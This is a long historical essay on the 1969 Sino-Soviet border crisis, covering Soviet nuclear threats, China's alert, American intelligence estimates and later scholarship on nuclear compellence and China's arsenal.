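The nuclear hints came through radio and newspapers, never directly from Soviet leaders. On 15 March a broadcast in Mandarin told Chinese listeners that Soviet rockets had practically unlimited range and that China had no nuclear missiles. When Western newspapers reported a threat, Moscow denied having made one. A CIA study of Soviet border policy helps explain why Moscow used hints it could deny. Chinese patrols kept their probes small enough that a massive response would have been hard to justify, but Moscow still had to make the threat of one credible. Because Moscow could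 deny the hints, making them carried little risk, but this also allowed Beijing to ignore them.

Later Soviet signals took more effort and carried more risk. In June Soviet bombers moved from the west to Siberia and Mongolia and practised attacks on Chinese nuclear sites. In August Moscow announced that Vladimir Tolubko, a former deputy commander of its missile forces, now led the Far Eastern Military District. Then on 13 August Soviet troops with armoured vehicles and two helicopters ambushed a Chinese unit at Tielieketi in Xinjiang, the western region that held important Chinese nuclear facilities. The ambush surprised Mao, who had agreed with a July report by four marshals that a big war was unlikely.

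### The airport meeting and China's nuclear alert

On 27 August the CIA's director, Richard Helms, told reporters that Moscow had been asking Communist governments in Eastern Europe how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear programme. Chinese leaders immediately ordered war preparations, including air-raid shelters and plans to evacuate cities. An order of 28 August to the border regions also required rival political factions to stop fighting and hand back their weapons, and strikers to return to work. The army could surround the stronghold of any faction that refused. American analysts noticed that the order helped Mao regain control at home, so fear of an attack does not fully explain the scale of the preparations.

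While in Hanoi for the funeral of Ho Chi Minh, North Vietnam's leader, Kosygin asked the Vietnamese to propose a meeting to the Chinese. Mao hesitated for several days before agreeing. Some Chinese leaders suspected that Kosygin's plane would carry commandos, a trick the Soviets had used in Czechoslovakia, and Mao moved troops to Beijing airport.

At the airport on 11 September, Zhou asked Kosygin about the rumours of an attack. He said that Moscow must know how little China's nuclear forces could do, and that China was preoccupied with the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the party and society. But he warned that if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and "fight to the bitter end". A week later he wrote to Kosygin to confirm what he took to be their agreement that both sides would leave the border as it was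 and that neither would attack the other with any forces, including nuclear ones.

Washington had to guess at what had happened. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, noted in his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that American monitors had heard no attacks on China in the Soviet media since the meeting. One of his explanations was that Beijing had asked for the meeting because it feared a strike on its weapons plants. He was right about the fear, but Kosygin had asked for the meeting.

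The meeting calmed Beijing for only a few days. When Chinese Politburo members reread the minutes, they noticed that Kosygin had never ruled out a nuclear strike. They also learned that senior Soviet officials had not met him at the airport when he returned, and took this to mean that he had not spoken for his government. On 16 September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with close KGB connections, wrote in the *London Evening News* that the world would learn of any attack on Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site, only afterwards. China tested two nuclear devices later that month but did not announce the tests until October.

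In its *Statement of the PRC 7 Oct 1969 Regarding Border Dispute* (1969), China said there was "no reason whatsoever" to fight a war over the boundary and warned that a raid on its strategic sites would mean war. China and the Soviet Union had already agreed to open border talks in Beijing on 20 October.

The agreement made Lin Biao more frightened. He had expected an attack on 1 October, China's National Day, and when none came, he and others took the quiet as a sign that one was coming. They now feared that the plane bringing the Soviet negotiators might carry nuclear weapons. On 14 October the party told its leaders to leave Beijing before the talks. Mao went to Wuhan, Lin to Suzhou, and the high command to a bunker in the hills west of the capital.

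On 18 October Lin ordered the armed forces to disperse their tanks, aircraft and artillery. A separate directive told the Second Artillery, which controlled China's nuclear missiles, to prepare to launch. According to Gerson, this is the only time China has put its nuclear forces on full alert. Lin insisted that Mao personally approve any launch, but he had not asked Mao before ordering the alert. The alert also included the DF-3, a missile not yet in service.

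Much of this account comes from the memoirs of Lin's secretary, published in 1989, long after Lin had died in disgrace, so its portrait of a minister who would not sleep until the Soviet plane had landed may be somewhat distorted. The risk was real in any case, because if Soviet intelligence had detected the launch preparations, Moscow might have taken them for the start of an attack and struck first. The plane landed without incident, and the talks opened on 20 October.

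### Whether Moscow planned to strike

The most famous evidence comes from a lunch on 18 August between Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as second secretary at the Soviet embassy in Washington, and William Stearman, a Vietnam specialist in the State Department's intelligence bureau. Davydov asked "point blank" what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman replied that he could not predict exactly, but that the United States would be seriously concerned and would want to keep out.

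Burr leaves open whether Davydov was helping to intimidate China, testing American reactions to real contingency plans, or both. Davydov's question best fits a test of reactions. A diplomat of his rank is unlikely to have known of a decision to attack, though he could have passed on a question without knowing of one. But at the same lunch he described the Xinjiang ambush as a signal that China could not "continue to get away with" provocations. That remark sounds more like a message meant to intimidate, and Moscow could expect it to be passed on.

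Soviet officials also sounded out the Communist parties of Australia, Finland and Italy. The approach to the Australian party looks most like a bluff, because Burr describes that party as pro-Chinese, and a government planning a surprise attack has little reason to warn its victim's friends. The approaches to East European governments look more like a test of reactions, since Moscow would have needed to know whether its allies would support it. In April Kosygin's son-in-law had said in Boston that the Soviet Union would "eventually" have to destroy China's nuclear arsenal. The remark expressed an attitude and perhaps a threat, but it did not describe a scheduled attack.

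Helms's briefing shows that the CIA believed the soundings had taken place, but this is compatible with all three explanations and so reveals almost nothing about Soviet intentions. Helms did not mention that Moscow had also approached the United States, and it is unclear why he went public. If the soundings were a bluff, American confirmation made it much more effective. Chinese leaders could dismiss a Soviet broadcast as propaganda, but Washington had no obvious reason to make Moscow's threats sound more serious.

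Only *Breaking with Moscow* (1985), the memoir of Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, describes a real argument about a strike. Shevchenko wrote that after the 2 March ambush Defence Minister Andrei Grechko wanted "unrestricted use" of multi-megaton bombs to end the Chinese threat for good. Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, objected that a massive attack would mean world war and that a few bombs would not stop a country of China's size from fighting on. If the memoir is accurate, at least one minister wanted much more than a disarming strike.

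But Shevchenko was working at the United Nations in New York in 1969, so he probably heard about this argument secondhand. Burr also found an American record of Shevchenko telling an American diplomat on 5 September that China was wrong to think the Kremlin would not use "larger-than-tactical nuclear weapons". He appears much less hawkish in the memoir. He may have been repeating an official line in 1969 or making himself look better in the memoir, and in either case he is not a strong witness.

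Soviet military movements are harder to dismiss. The Soviets held bombing exercises in June, and in late August American intelligence detected that their air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which can mean that aircraft are being prepared for an attack. Kissinger later called this "at a minimum" a brutal warning. But Moscow must have expected the Americans to notice, so the halt could have been a signal as well as a preparation.

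Gerson finds no available evidence that Moscow seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, but thinks its planners probably considered one among other options. The case that Moscow seriously considered a conventional strike is somewhat stronger, and the CIA thought a conventional air raid would be its most attractive military option. A joint American intelligence estimate of 1971 concluded that Soviet leaders had surely reviewed several options but had used the hints mainly to push China into talks. The evidence best fits a bluff backed by contingency plans, but the Soviet records are too incomplete to rule out that some leaders wanted to go further.

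### How American officials judged the odds

In January 1967 Alfred Jenkins, a China analyst on the White House staff, considered the possibility of a Soviet "nuclear tonsillectomy" on China and concluded that Moscow would not dare. By 12 August 1969 the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that there was "some chance" of a Soviet strike on China's nuclear and missile sites.

Allen Whiting, a China scholar who had recently left the State Department, was more alarmed. He had seen classified reports on the Soviet deployments, and in mid-August he briefed Kissinger, who apparently had not known of them. Kissinger asked for something he could show Nixon, and Whiting wrote it overnight. In that paper, dated 16 August, he warned of "an increasing probability" of a Soviet attack, presumably on China's nuclear forces. He wanted Washington to discourage a wider war and assure Beijing that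 the United States was not colluding with Moscow. He also saw an opportunity, because China now needed the United States as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

State Department analysts were calmer, arguing that Soviet planners could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, that China could rebuild, and that a raid might start a long war. The embassy in Moscow added that it would expect the Soviet government to do more to prepare the public if an attack were coming. On 10 September Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon that Davydov's questions were probably "curiosities rather than signals", and put the chance of a strike at "substantially less than fifty-fifty". This is a loose estimate, since it would cover both 5 per cent and 35 per cent.

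Kissinger disagreed. He wrote in the margin of a staff paper that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly", though he added that this did not mean they intended to attack. He differed with Rogers less about the odds of an attack than about the effect of the question, since a third power can be drawn into a threat just by listening to it. In a memorandum of 29 September he told Nixon that Moscow might be using the Americans to give the impression that it was secretly consulting them and that they would accept an attack.

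On 28 August, William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, wrote that a limited war between China and the Soviet Union was "by no means a disaster for the US" and might be a "solution" to the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Kissinger called Hyland's paper "1st rate". The State Department's academic consultants took the opposite view the next day. They expected a Soviet attack to inflame Chinese nationalism, strengthen Mao and unsettle Asia and Europe, even if Moscow used no nuclear weapons.

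Hyland's remark has added to the suspicion that the Nixon administration was willing to accept a Soviet attack on China in return for help in ending the Vietnam War. The journalist Patrick Tyler argued this, though Burr calls the thesis controversial. Hyland's memorandum shows that a White House adviser could see an advantage in a Sino-Soviet war, but it is not evidence of a bargain with Moscow.

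### The American plans of 1963 and 1964

American officials had considered using force against China's nuclear programme before 1969. In July 1963 President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy to the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Burr writes that signing the Limited Test Ban Treaty was as far as Moscow would go in pressing China.

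A study by Robert Johnson of the State Department then weakened the case for an attack by concluding that China's bomb required no change in American policy, which could go on relying on nuclear deterrence. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) recounts that Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it favourably. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had favoured preventive action. Robert Komer, a White House aide, told him that if Johnson was right there would be "less incentive for us" to strike. The article's title overstates the study's effect, however, because military planning continued at the Pentagon and the CIA.

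In September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack on China's nuclear facilities but wanted to explore joint action with Moscow. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the idea with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who did not encourage it. In 1969, the Soviet diplomat Boris Davydov asked William Stearman of the State Department how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on those facilities, and Stearman did not encourage it either. Both times, one power asked the other about an attack on China before committing itself, which suggests that neither thought it could safely ignore the other's reaction.

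### The claim that Nixon threatened nuclear war

In April 2010, an article by Liu Chenshan in *Wenshi Cankao*, a Chinese history magazine, claimed that the United States had stopped a Soviet attack. According to the article, Kissinger told Dobrynin that Nixon had signed an order to prepare nuclear retaliation against more than 130 Soviet cities and military bases. The plan would take effect as soon as Soviet missiles left the ground.

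The American records contradict this. Officials spent the autumn discussing how to stay neutral, and Kissinger said in November that supporting China "would be practically to declare war on the USSR". He did want to lean towards China, but through steps such as trade. Gerson found only one mention of American nuclear forces in this connection, a crisis-planning committee's recommendation to raise their readiness if the Soviet Union attacked China with nuclear weapons.

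Kissinger's memorandum of 29 September is the strongest documentary evidence against the claim that Nixon had already threatened to destroy Soviet cities. In it he asked Nixon to let the State Department prepare guidance "deploring reports" of a planned Soviet strike. Nixon initialled the request, but it is unclear whether it went any further. He would have had little need to consider such a mild statement if he had already made the threat.

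Dobrynin's own reports offer a partial check. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, which introduces the two men's records of their talks, Kissinger notes that Dobrynin mentioned China less often than Kissinger did between 1969 and 1971. Dobrynin also conveyed little of the worry about China that Kissinger remembered hearing from him. An omission from Dobrynin's reports on China therefore proves little in ordinary matters, but it is very hard to believe that an ambassador would not tell Moscow that it faced nuclear war.

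### The American alert of October 1969

The United States did secretly raise the readiness of its nuclear forces in October 1969, which may have contributed to the story. From 13 October, Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber and missile force, stopped training flights and put more nuclear-armed bombers on ground alert. On 27 October it began sending B-52s with nuclear weapons over Alaska towards the Soviet Union and back.

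In *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), the political scientist Scott Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri concluded that Nixon ordered the 1969 nuclear alert to make Soviet leaders believe he might do anything to end the Vietnam War, so that they would press North Vietnam to compromise. The rival explanation is that he meant to deter a Soviet attack on China. The alert did overlap with the war scare in China, and American officials had discussed the possibility of a Soviet attack for weeks.

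The dates fit better with an alert prompted by Vietnam than with one meant to protect China. China had publicly accepted border talks on 7 October, before the alert began, and the bomber flights started a week after the talks opened. By then the danger of a Soviet strike had receded, but Nixon was still frustrated over Vietnam. An alert to protect China would also have needed a message telling Moscow that China was the reason, and there is no sign of one in the American debate over the border crisis.

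Lin Biao's order of 18 October came in the middle of this American alert. For a time, China and the United States both had nuclear forces on raised readiness, China because of a plane carrying Soviet negotiators and the United States probably because of the war in Vietnam. A Soviet officer who detected both alerts could easily have thought they were connected.

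## China's small arsenal in force data and comparative studies

By a CIA count that Gerson cites, China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers when Lin Biao put its nuclear force on alert in October 1969, and a capable opponent could have destroyed them all on the ground. China was relying on minimum deterrence when perhaps none of its weapons would have reached their targets. Its position improved during the 1970s, but more slowly than its rivals expected.

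### What China could hit, and when

Soviet aid gave China its first strategic equipment. According to *Discussion*, part of a 1972 handbook by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), Moscow supplied two Tu-16 jet bombers, 13 older Tu-4 propeller bombers, three types of surface-to-surface missile and plans for a missile submarine, all before 1960. But China had no strategic weapons that could strike the Soviet Union until 1966. Most of the figures below come from the CIA's *The Sino-Soviet Relationship* (1973), a joint estimate by the American intelligence agencies. The range of the DF-3 and the details of the last two missiles come from a 1992 history of the Chinese missile programme by John Lewis and Hua Di.

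| Weapon | In service | Number | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-2 missile | 1966 | Fewer than 10 in 1969 | About 1,100 km: the southern Soviet Far East and the eastern edge of Mongolia |
| Chinese-built Tu-16 bomber | Production from late 1968 | About 60 in 1973 | Targets around China's borders |
| DF-3 missile | 1971 | 25 to 40 launchers in 1973 | About 2,650 km: nearly all of the border area and many Siberian cities |
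| DF-4 missile | About 1980 | Few | The western Soviet Union, including Moscow |
| DF-5 missile | 1981 | A handful at first | The continental United States |

When Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, no Chinese missile could reach Moscow or the American mainland. The CIA expected a missile that could hit Moscow, evidently the DF-4, as early as 1974, which was about six years too soon. It also thought that Soviet planners "almost certainly" assumed the worst about Chinese progress. If so, China got some deterrent value from missiles it had not yet built.

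China placed many of its DF-3 missiles in the east-central part of the country, where they could reach both Soviet territory and American bases in Asia. Its small force was not aimed mainly at the Soviet Union, and even in 1973 the CIA saw no marked anti-Soviet bias in the deployment. A state that needs its missiles only for retaliation can use the same missile to deter either of two rivals, as long as it does not have to fight both at once.

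Chinese planners put the survival of their missiles first. Some DF-2 units kept their equipment miles away from launch sites that had few recognisable features, and China dug caves to shelter its missiles. Between 1966 and about 1970, Moscow shut down all its medium- and intermediate-range missile sites in the Far East that Chinese missiles could reach. American analysts described this as a possible reaction to the DF-2. If it was, a very small and vulnerable force had led a far stronger rival to rearrange its own missile force.

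### What a Soviet disarming strike had to destroy

An annex to the 1973 estimate describes how the Soviet General Staff might have planned an attack on China's nuclear forces. The DIA wrote it because the National Security Council staff wanted a military planner's view, and the other intelligence agencies did not endorse the details. The annex lists 257 aiming points, based on information from May 1973, and marks 59 of them as urgent because China could soon have used them to retaliate.

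| Target | Urgent | Less urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launch sites | 29 | 1 |
| Missile caves and silos | – | 141 |
| Missile command centres | 12 | – |
| Missile support sites | – | 20 |
| Test and research launch sites | 6 | 6 |
| Bomber bases and dispersal fields | 12 | 11 |
| Nuclear materials and weapons plants | – | 18 |
| Nuclear submarine base | – | 1 |
| Total | 59 | 198 |

Caves and silos made up more than half of the target list, although China had at most about 40 launchers for its main missile. An attacker had to hit every place where a missile might be, some of them with more than one weapon. The DIA objected to the popular description of such an attack as "surgical".

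In computer simulations of a Soviet attack on China, the Soviet Union used 198 missiles and 127 bombers in one version and 128 missiles and 192 bombers in another. Moscow would still have had at least 1,250 intercontinental missiles and almost all its submarine missiles, so the attack would not have left it defenceless against the United States. But China might have retaliated with its surviving weapons. In the worst simulated case, after an attack by 260 missiles and 193 bombers, Chinese retaliation killed 1.1 million people in Soviet cities east of the Urals.

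The DIA thought Moscow would still consider Chinese retaliation unlikely, because it would invite far greater destruction. According to the main estimate, retaliation would indeed be an act of "pure vengeance", but Soviet leaders would probably not stake major cities on Chinese restraint. That seems the better judgement, especially after the panic in Beijing in October 1969.

Conventional bombing would have avoided the political damage of using nuclear weapons first. The DIA calculated that it would take about 32,000 tons of bombs over seven days to set China's nuclear programme back by three to six years. The bombing would have hit the plants that made the weapons but left the existing missiles ready to fire.

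These figures describe 1973, and the target list in 1969 would have been much shorter. China had not yet deployed the DF-3 and had few bombers. The CIA concluded in 1973 that the best time for Moscow to disarm China by force had passed. But Moscow had not attacked during that time, so the size of the Chinese arsenal cannot fully explain Soviet restraint. The same analysts wrote that Soviet leaders would also have worried that the United States might exploit their war with China, build more strategic weapons or abandon détente. The United States therefore gave China some protection without promising to defend it.

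### The chance that one weapon survives

Suppose China has *n* nuclear weapons and each survives a first attack with probability *p*, independently of the others. The attacker destroys all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each weapon, then *p* = 0.05. With ten weapons, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

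| Number of weapons | Each survives with chance 5% | Each survives with chance 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 40 | 87% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

An attack that is very likely to destroy any particular weapon can thus be quite likely to leave at least one intact. Going from ten weapons to 40 helps China a great deal, but each further weapon adds less than the one before.

Doubt about *n*, the number of weapons, does not always help the weaker side. If the attacker knows that China has 25 weapons, each with a 5 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 72 per cent. If the attacker instead thinks that 10 and 40 weapons are equally likely, the chance is the average of 40 and 87 per cent, or about 64 per cent. The average number of weapons is the same in both cases, but the risk to the attacker is lower in the second.

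The weaker side gains when the doubt is about weapons that the attacker has not found, because nobody can aim at a missile in an unknown place. Let *q* be the chance that China has at least one such weapon, and assume that it survives. The chance that China can still retaliate is then

1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With ten known weapons, *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.2, this comes to 28 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if there are no hidden weapons. Even if an attack destroys every known weapon, a 20 per cent risk remains, which the attacker can reduce only with better intelligence. The CIA believed that Soviet leaders were in this position and probably did not think they had located all of China's strategic weapons.

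Real weapons do not survive independently of one another, since an attack on the 12 command centres might have disabled many missiles at once. Any missile that escaped would still have had to launch and reach its target. Scholars therefore increasingly treat second-strike capability as a matter of degree. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of conventional threats in nuclear crises, cites calculations by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang in which the chance of Chinese retaliation varies with the scenario and the size of the response. The chance needed to deter an attack also depends on what the attacker stands to gain. In 1969, for example, the Soviet Union would have risked Vladivostok to destroy a few missiles that could not reach Moscow.

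### Did the Soviet threats work?

Gerson counts 1969 as a rare success for nuclear compellence, because China agreed to talks within weeks of learning about the Soviet soundings. The order of events supports this reading, but Mao had wanted to prepare for talks as early as March, so the threats may have affected the timing of negotiations more than China's willingness to negotiate.

They also gained Moscow little in the border negotiations, which lasted for decades. Chinese officials complained of having to negotiate under the threat of the Soviet atomic bomb. By 1973, according to the CIA, China had become more restrained on the border but had not changed its basic negotiating position or its territorial claims. The Soviet Union had let the Chinese return to some disputed places, including Zhenbao.

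Gerson also argues that China tried to deter a nuclear attack mainly with its huge army. Mao told the Australian Communist E. F. Hill in November 1968 that China was, in a sense, "still a non-nuclear power" and would have to fight with conventional weapons. In July 1969 the four marshals who advised the leadership wrote that China would turn any Soviet attack into a long ground war. Most Soviet military specialists did not expect China to be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons, but they feared a war against an enormous population. Some officials in Moscow wanted to lay nuclear mines along the border.

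This second claim is harder to establish than the first, because China's army could have deterred an attack only if Moscow seriously considered one, and Gerson acknowledges that the evidence for this is mixed. The compellence required only that Beijing believe the threat. Gerson's account of Soviet fears draws partly on *Do Nascent WMD Arsenals Deter?*, a 2003 article by Lyle Goldstein on whether a new, small arsenal protects its owner. A scholar could answer no, because manpower mattered more, and still think that Soviet threats made China negotiate.

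Other scholars use the crisis to test a general claim about nuclear coercion. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) distinguishes "nuclear coercionists", who think a state with a nuclear advantage is more likely to win a crisis, from "skeptics", who think the bomb gives almost no leverage for making demands. The published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), argues that both camps overlook how states get into crises. A government that expects a nuclear threat and thinks it would have to give in can avoid the confrontation. The governments that go ahead tend to be well matched in commitment and capability, so nobody can predict the winner from their arsenals. If the threat comes as a surprise, the target had no chance to stay out, and the nuclear balance should matter more.

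On this theory, the Soviet advantage should have mattered in 1969 if China did not foresee a nuclear threat when it planned the Zhenbao ambush. Gerson's evidence suggests it did not, since Chinese leaders apparently gave the nuclear balance no weight. But China had some warning. In September 1964 Khrushchev had answered Mao's territorial claims by mentioning the Soviet Union's "unlimited" means of waging war, and Mao had asked foreign visitors whether they thought Moscow might attack. China seems to have discounted this warning, so the threat in 1969 was not entirely unforeseen.

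Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* that advocates of a larger American arsenal wrongly cite four crises, including the one in 1969, as proof that nuclear superiority brings leverage. In their view, leaders in such crises found superiority irrelevant at best and dangerous at worst.

The Zhenbao ambush supports them, since overwhelming Soviet superiority did not prevent it. Moscow's threat in August and September to destroy China's nuclear sites supports them less, because it frightened Beijing partly on account of China having so few weapons and being unable to protect those weapons. China's vulnerability gave the Soviet Union leverage, but Moscow needed only a small part of its roughly 10,500 warheads to make the threat, so the thousands of others probably added none.

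The political scientist Hyun-Binn Cho treats the disagreement as the puzzle to explain. *Leveraging the Specter of Nuclear War*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar by Cho, notes that both camps cite 1969 in their favour and that the main datasets on nuclear coercion code it differently. Statistical studies have few cases of nuclear compellence to work with, so recoding one from failure to success can affect their results.

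Coding the case in a single success-or-failure column is difficult partly because researchers must decide what Moscow demanded. Moscow succeeded if it wanted talks, but failed if it wanted China to accept the Soviet border. If it wanted an end to Chinese ambushes, it largely succeeded, though Soviet artillery and the August attack in Xinjiang may have done as much as the nuclear hints to stop them.

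Coders also have to decide whether Moscow's deniable hints count as a nuclear threat. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann quote the political scientist Robert Art's observation that nuclear threats have usually been "guarded, ambiguous" or easy to back away from. Military moves are also hard to interpret. Perkovich (2026) uses the alert of Soviet missile forces in March 1969 to show that a government may raise readiness to prepare an attack, send a signal or protect its weapons from an enemy strike.

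*The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (Logan 2022) criticises studies that rely on warhead counts to measure the nuclear balance. Using American and Soviet archives and interviews, Logan found that leaders judged the balance inconsistently and subjectively. In 1969, one government could consider China's ten missiles negligible while another considered them a reason for caution.

Logan has since re-examined the crisis with Joseph Torigian, a scholar of Soviet and Chinese elite politics, using hundreds of sources from at least eight countries, including Albania, India and Japan. CISAC's *The 1969 Nuclear Crisis* (2024), which summarises their research for a Stanford University seminar, stresses psychology and politics within the two leaderships alongside the nuclear balance, and does not class the outcome as a success or a failure. This suits the evidence better than coding it as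 one or the other, because the Soviet threats helped bring China into talks sooner but also frightened Lin Biao into an alert that could have led to war. Moscow can hardly have wanted the alert, and a record of successful compellence would leave it out.

### Why China kept its force small

China's nuclear arsenal grew slowly even after 1969, and outside analysts still estimated it at only about 250 warheads in 2013. From its first test in 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. American analysts judged in 1973 that China would probably keep this promise even during a Soviet invasion, to avoid giving Moscow an excuse to use its far larger arsenal.

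One explanation is that Chinese leaders thought a small force was enough. In a 2010 article, *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros argued that Mao and his successor Deng Xiaoping saw nuclear weapons as a way to prevent attack and resist coercion, and saw little use for them in fighting a war. A leader with that view has no reason to match a rival's arsenal. Mao's belief that people matter more than weapons also fits this explanation, and in 1966 the Chinese army's newspaper called courage and self-sacrifice a "moral atom bomb".

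Lewis and Hua put more weight on technology. In their history, engineers worked towards missiles of set ranges, for many years without a detailed nuclear strategy. Politics also interrupted the work. The CIA described past Chinese weapons production as a series of surges and slowdowns with largely political causes, and the Cultural Revolution disrupted much of the state. On this account, China's force was small partly because of the difficulty of building more weapons.

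The technical explanation works well for 1969, when China was poor and its longer-range missiles did not yet work. The leaders' beliefs better explain the 1990s and 2000s, when China could have afforded several times as many warheads. Neither explanation shows that the small force was safe. Wu has argued that China long relied on its rivals' uncertainty about whether they could destroy all its weapons. This form of deterrence is cheap, but it becomes less reliable as satellites and other sensors make missiles easier to find.

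### China's present build-up

China no longer keeps so small a force. In 2021 American researchers using satellite images found three fields of new silos with room for about 300 missiles. The Pentagon's December 2025 annual report on China put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Even that would be far below the Russian and American totals.

The build-up makes a successful disarming strike much less plausible. If China had 300 missiles and each had a 1 per cent chance of surviving, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that at least one survived. Empty silos would also help, because an attacker that could not tell which silos held missiles would have to hit them all, as with the caves in 1973. A rival could no longer frighten Beijing as Moscow did in 1969, by suggesting that it might destroy China's nuclear force in a single raid.

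China's reason for wanting the larger force is less clear. It may be responding to American missile defences and precise conventional weapons, which reduce the chance that a small force could survive an attack and get through the defences. Or its leaders may have come to want the political weight of a larger arsenal, or more options in a war over Taiwan. The same silos would serve all these purposes, so analysts cannot infer China's motive from a warhead count.

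American planners have begun to respond without knowing the answer. In 2023 a congressional commission concluded that the United States needed a nuclear force that was larger, different in composition, or both to face Russia and China together. Preble and Ruiz criticise this reasoning because it assumes that the other two powers will not build more weapons in response. Washington and Moscow could largely ignore China when comparing their own arsenals while it had only a few dozen missiles, but that would be much harder if it had 1,000 warheads.

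## The Soviet burden of two fronts in intelligence estimates

Moscow prepared mainly for a ground war with China. From 1965 it built up an army and an air force in Soviet Asia and Mongolia while keeping its armies in Eastern Europe. American intelligence agencies followed the buildup closely because officials in Washington wanted to know how much Soviet military power was aimed at the United States and its allies.

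The Politburo probably decided on the build-up in the first half of 1965. The CIA concluded in 1973 that the Soviet Union was not responding to a Chinese build-up, because China's force on the border had not grown. Soviet leaders had failed to repair relations after Khrushchev's fall, could not tell where Chinese politics was heading, and worried that China would become bolder once it had usable nuclear weapons. Gerson lists the Soviet build-up among Mao's reasons for the ambush of March 1969, the kind of clash Moscow had wanted to avoid.

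### Counting divisions from the air

Analysts counted Soviet divisions mainly from satellite photographs, inferring a division when they saw regiments and support units based close together. The CIA's *Soviet Military Buildup Along the China Border and in Mongolia* identified about 39 divisions this way by September 1970, but did not try to assess their strength or readiness. Intercepted radio messages can help show which headquarters a regiment answers to, but censors removed most details about sources before releasing the estimates.

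The agencies also disagreed about when to start counting a division, so for the end of 1969 the DIA counted 27 near the border and the CIA counted 34. According to the 1973 estimate, the CIA counted a division when its first elements arrived, while the DIA waited until it reached a certain strength. But Ashton (1977), a DIA analyst, wrote in *The Share of the Soviet Defense Effort Attributable to Meeting the PRC* that the DIA tended to count divisions sooner than the CIA did. Either the rules had changed or one of the descriptions is wrong.

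The CIA's *The Soviet Military Buildup Along the Chinese Border* (March 1968) gives a baseline of 14 divisions for the years before the build-up. Later figures come from the CIA's *Soviet Military Forces in the Far East* (1981), *The Readiness of Soviet Ground Forces* (1982) and *Soviet Strategy and Capabilities for Multitheater War* (1985). The 1978 figure comes from a newspaper article, *Soviet build-up widens odds against China*, which relied on unnamed sources.

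| Date | Divisions | Combat aircraft | Missiles | Source and date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1962 | 14 | – | – | CIA, 1968 |
| 1964 | 16 | 180 | None assigned to China | Ashton, 1977 |
| 1969 | 30 | 605 | Intercontinental missiles arriving | Ashton, 1977 |
| September 1970 | About 39 | – | – | CIA, about 1970 |
| 1973 | 43 | 1,150 | 220 short-range nuclear launchers | CIA, 1973 |
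| 1976 | 41 | 1,210 | 190 SS-11 intercontinental missiles | Ashton, 1977 |
| 1978 | 44 | – | – | Newspaper report, 1978 |
| 1981 | About three times the 1965 number | About five times the 1965 number | Over half of all SS-20s able to hit China | CIA, 1981 |
| January 1982 | 56 | – | – | CIA, 1982 |
| 1985 | About 50 | Over a quarter of the tactical air force | – | CIA, 1985 |

These figures are not directly comparable. The fall from 43 divisions to 41 was not a withdrawal, because the 1973 count included an airborne division in Turkestan that Ashton left out. The figure of about 50 for 1985 is inferred from the CIA's judgement that Moscow would need another 50 divisions to reach the 100 required for an attack on Beijing. All the estimates show fast growth until about 1972 and slower growth afterwards. The force stayed large until withdrawals began after 1986.

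The number of divisions is a poor guide to how many soldiers could fight at short notice. In 1982 the CIA distinguished six levels of manning in the Soviet army. Divisions in Eastern Europe had nearly all their wartime soldiers, but many divisions elsewhere had between 5 and 40 per cent of theirs, and some consisted only of stored equipment. Of the 56 divisions facing China, 25 were "ready". Moscow could have called up reservists for the other 31 within 11 days, but bringing the whole force up to a minimum standard for an offensive would have taken about 50 days.

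In 1968, the CIA's *The Soviet Buildup Against China* projected as many as 30 divisions, most, if not all, of them combat-ready. By 1973, about 25 of the 43 divisions could have gone into action within three to five days. The definitions differ somewhat, but the number of usable divisions seems to have stayed at about 25 for the next nine years while the official count rose by 13.

The border districts also lacked men and vehicles. In 1973 the ground forces facing China had about 390,000 soldiers and needed another 375,000 to reach wartime strength. Only nine of the tank and motorized rifle divisions had all their armoured personnel carriers, so much of the infantry would have gone to war in cargo trucks.

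### Putting a price on the Chinese front

CIA analysts could not see from photographs what Soviet equipment cost, so they multiplied the number of each item they had counted by an estimated unit cost and added up the results. They did this once in roubles, at estimated Soviet prices, and once in dollars, to estimate what the United States would have paid for the same men and equipment.

The CIA estimated that the Soviet forces on the Chinese border cost 0.6 billion roubles in 1965, and put their cost in dollars at about $2.5 billion. That is roughly four dollars to the rouble, when the official exchange rate was little more than one. Conscripts explain part of the difference. The Soviet army paid them a few roubles a month, but in its dollar estimate the CIA counted each one at the cost of an American soldier.

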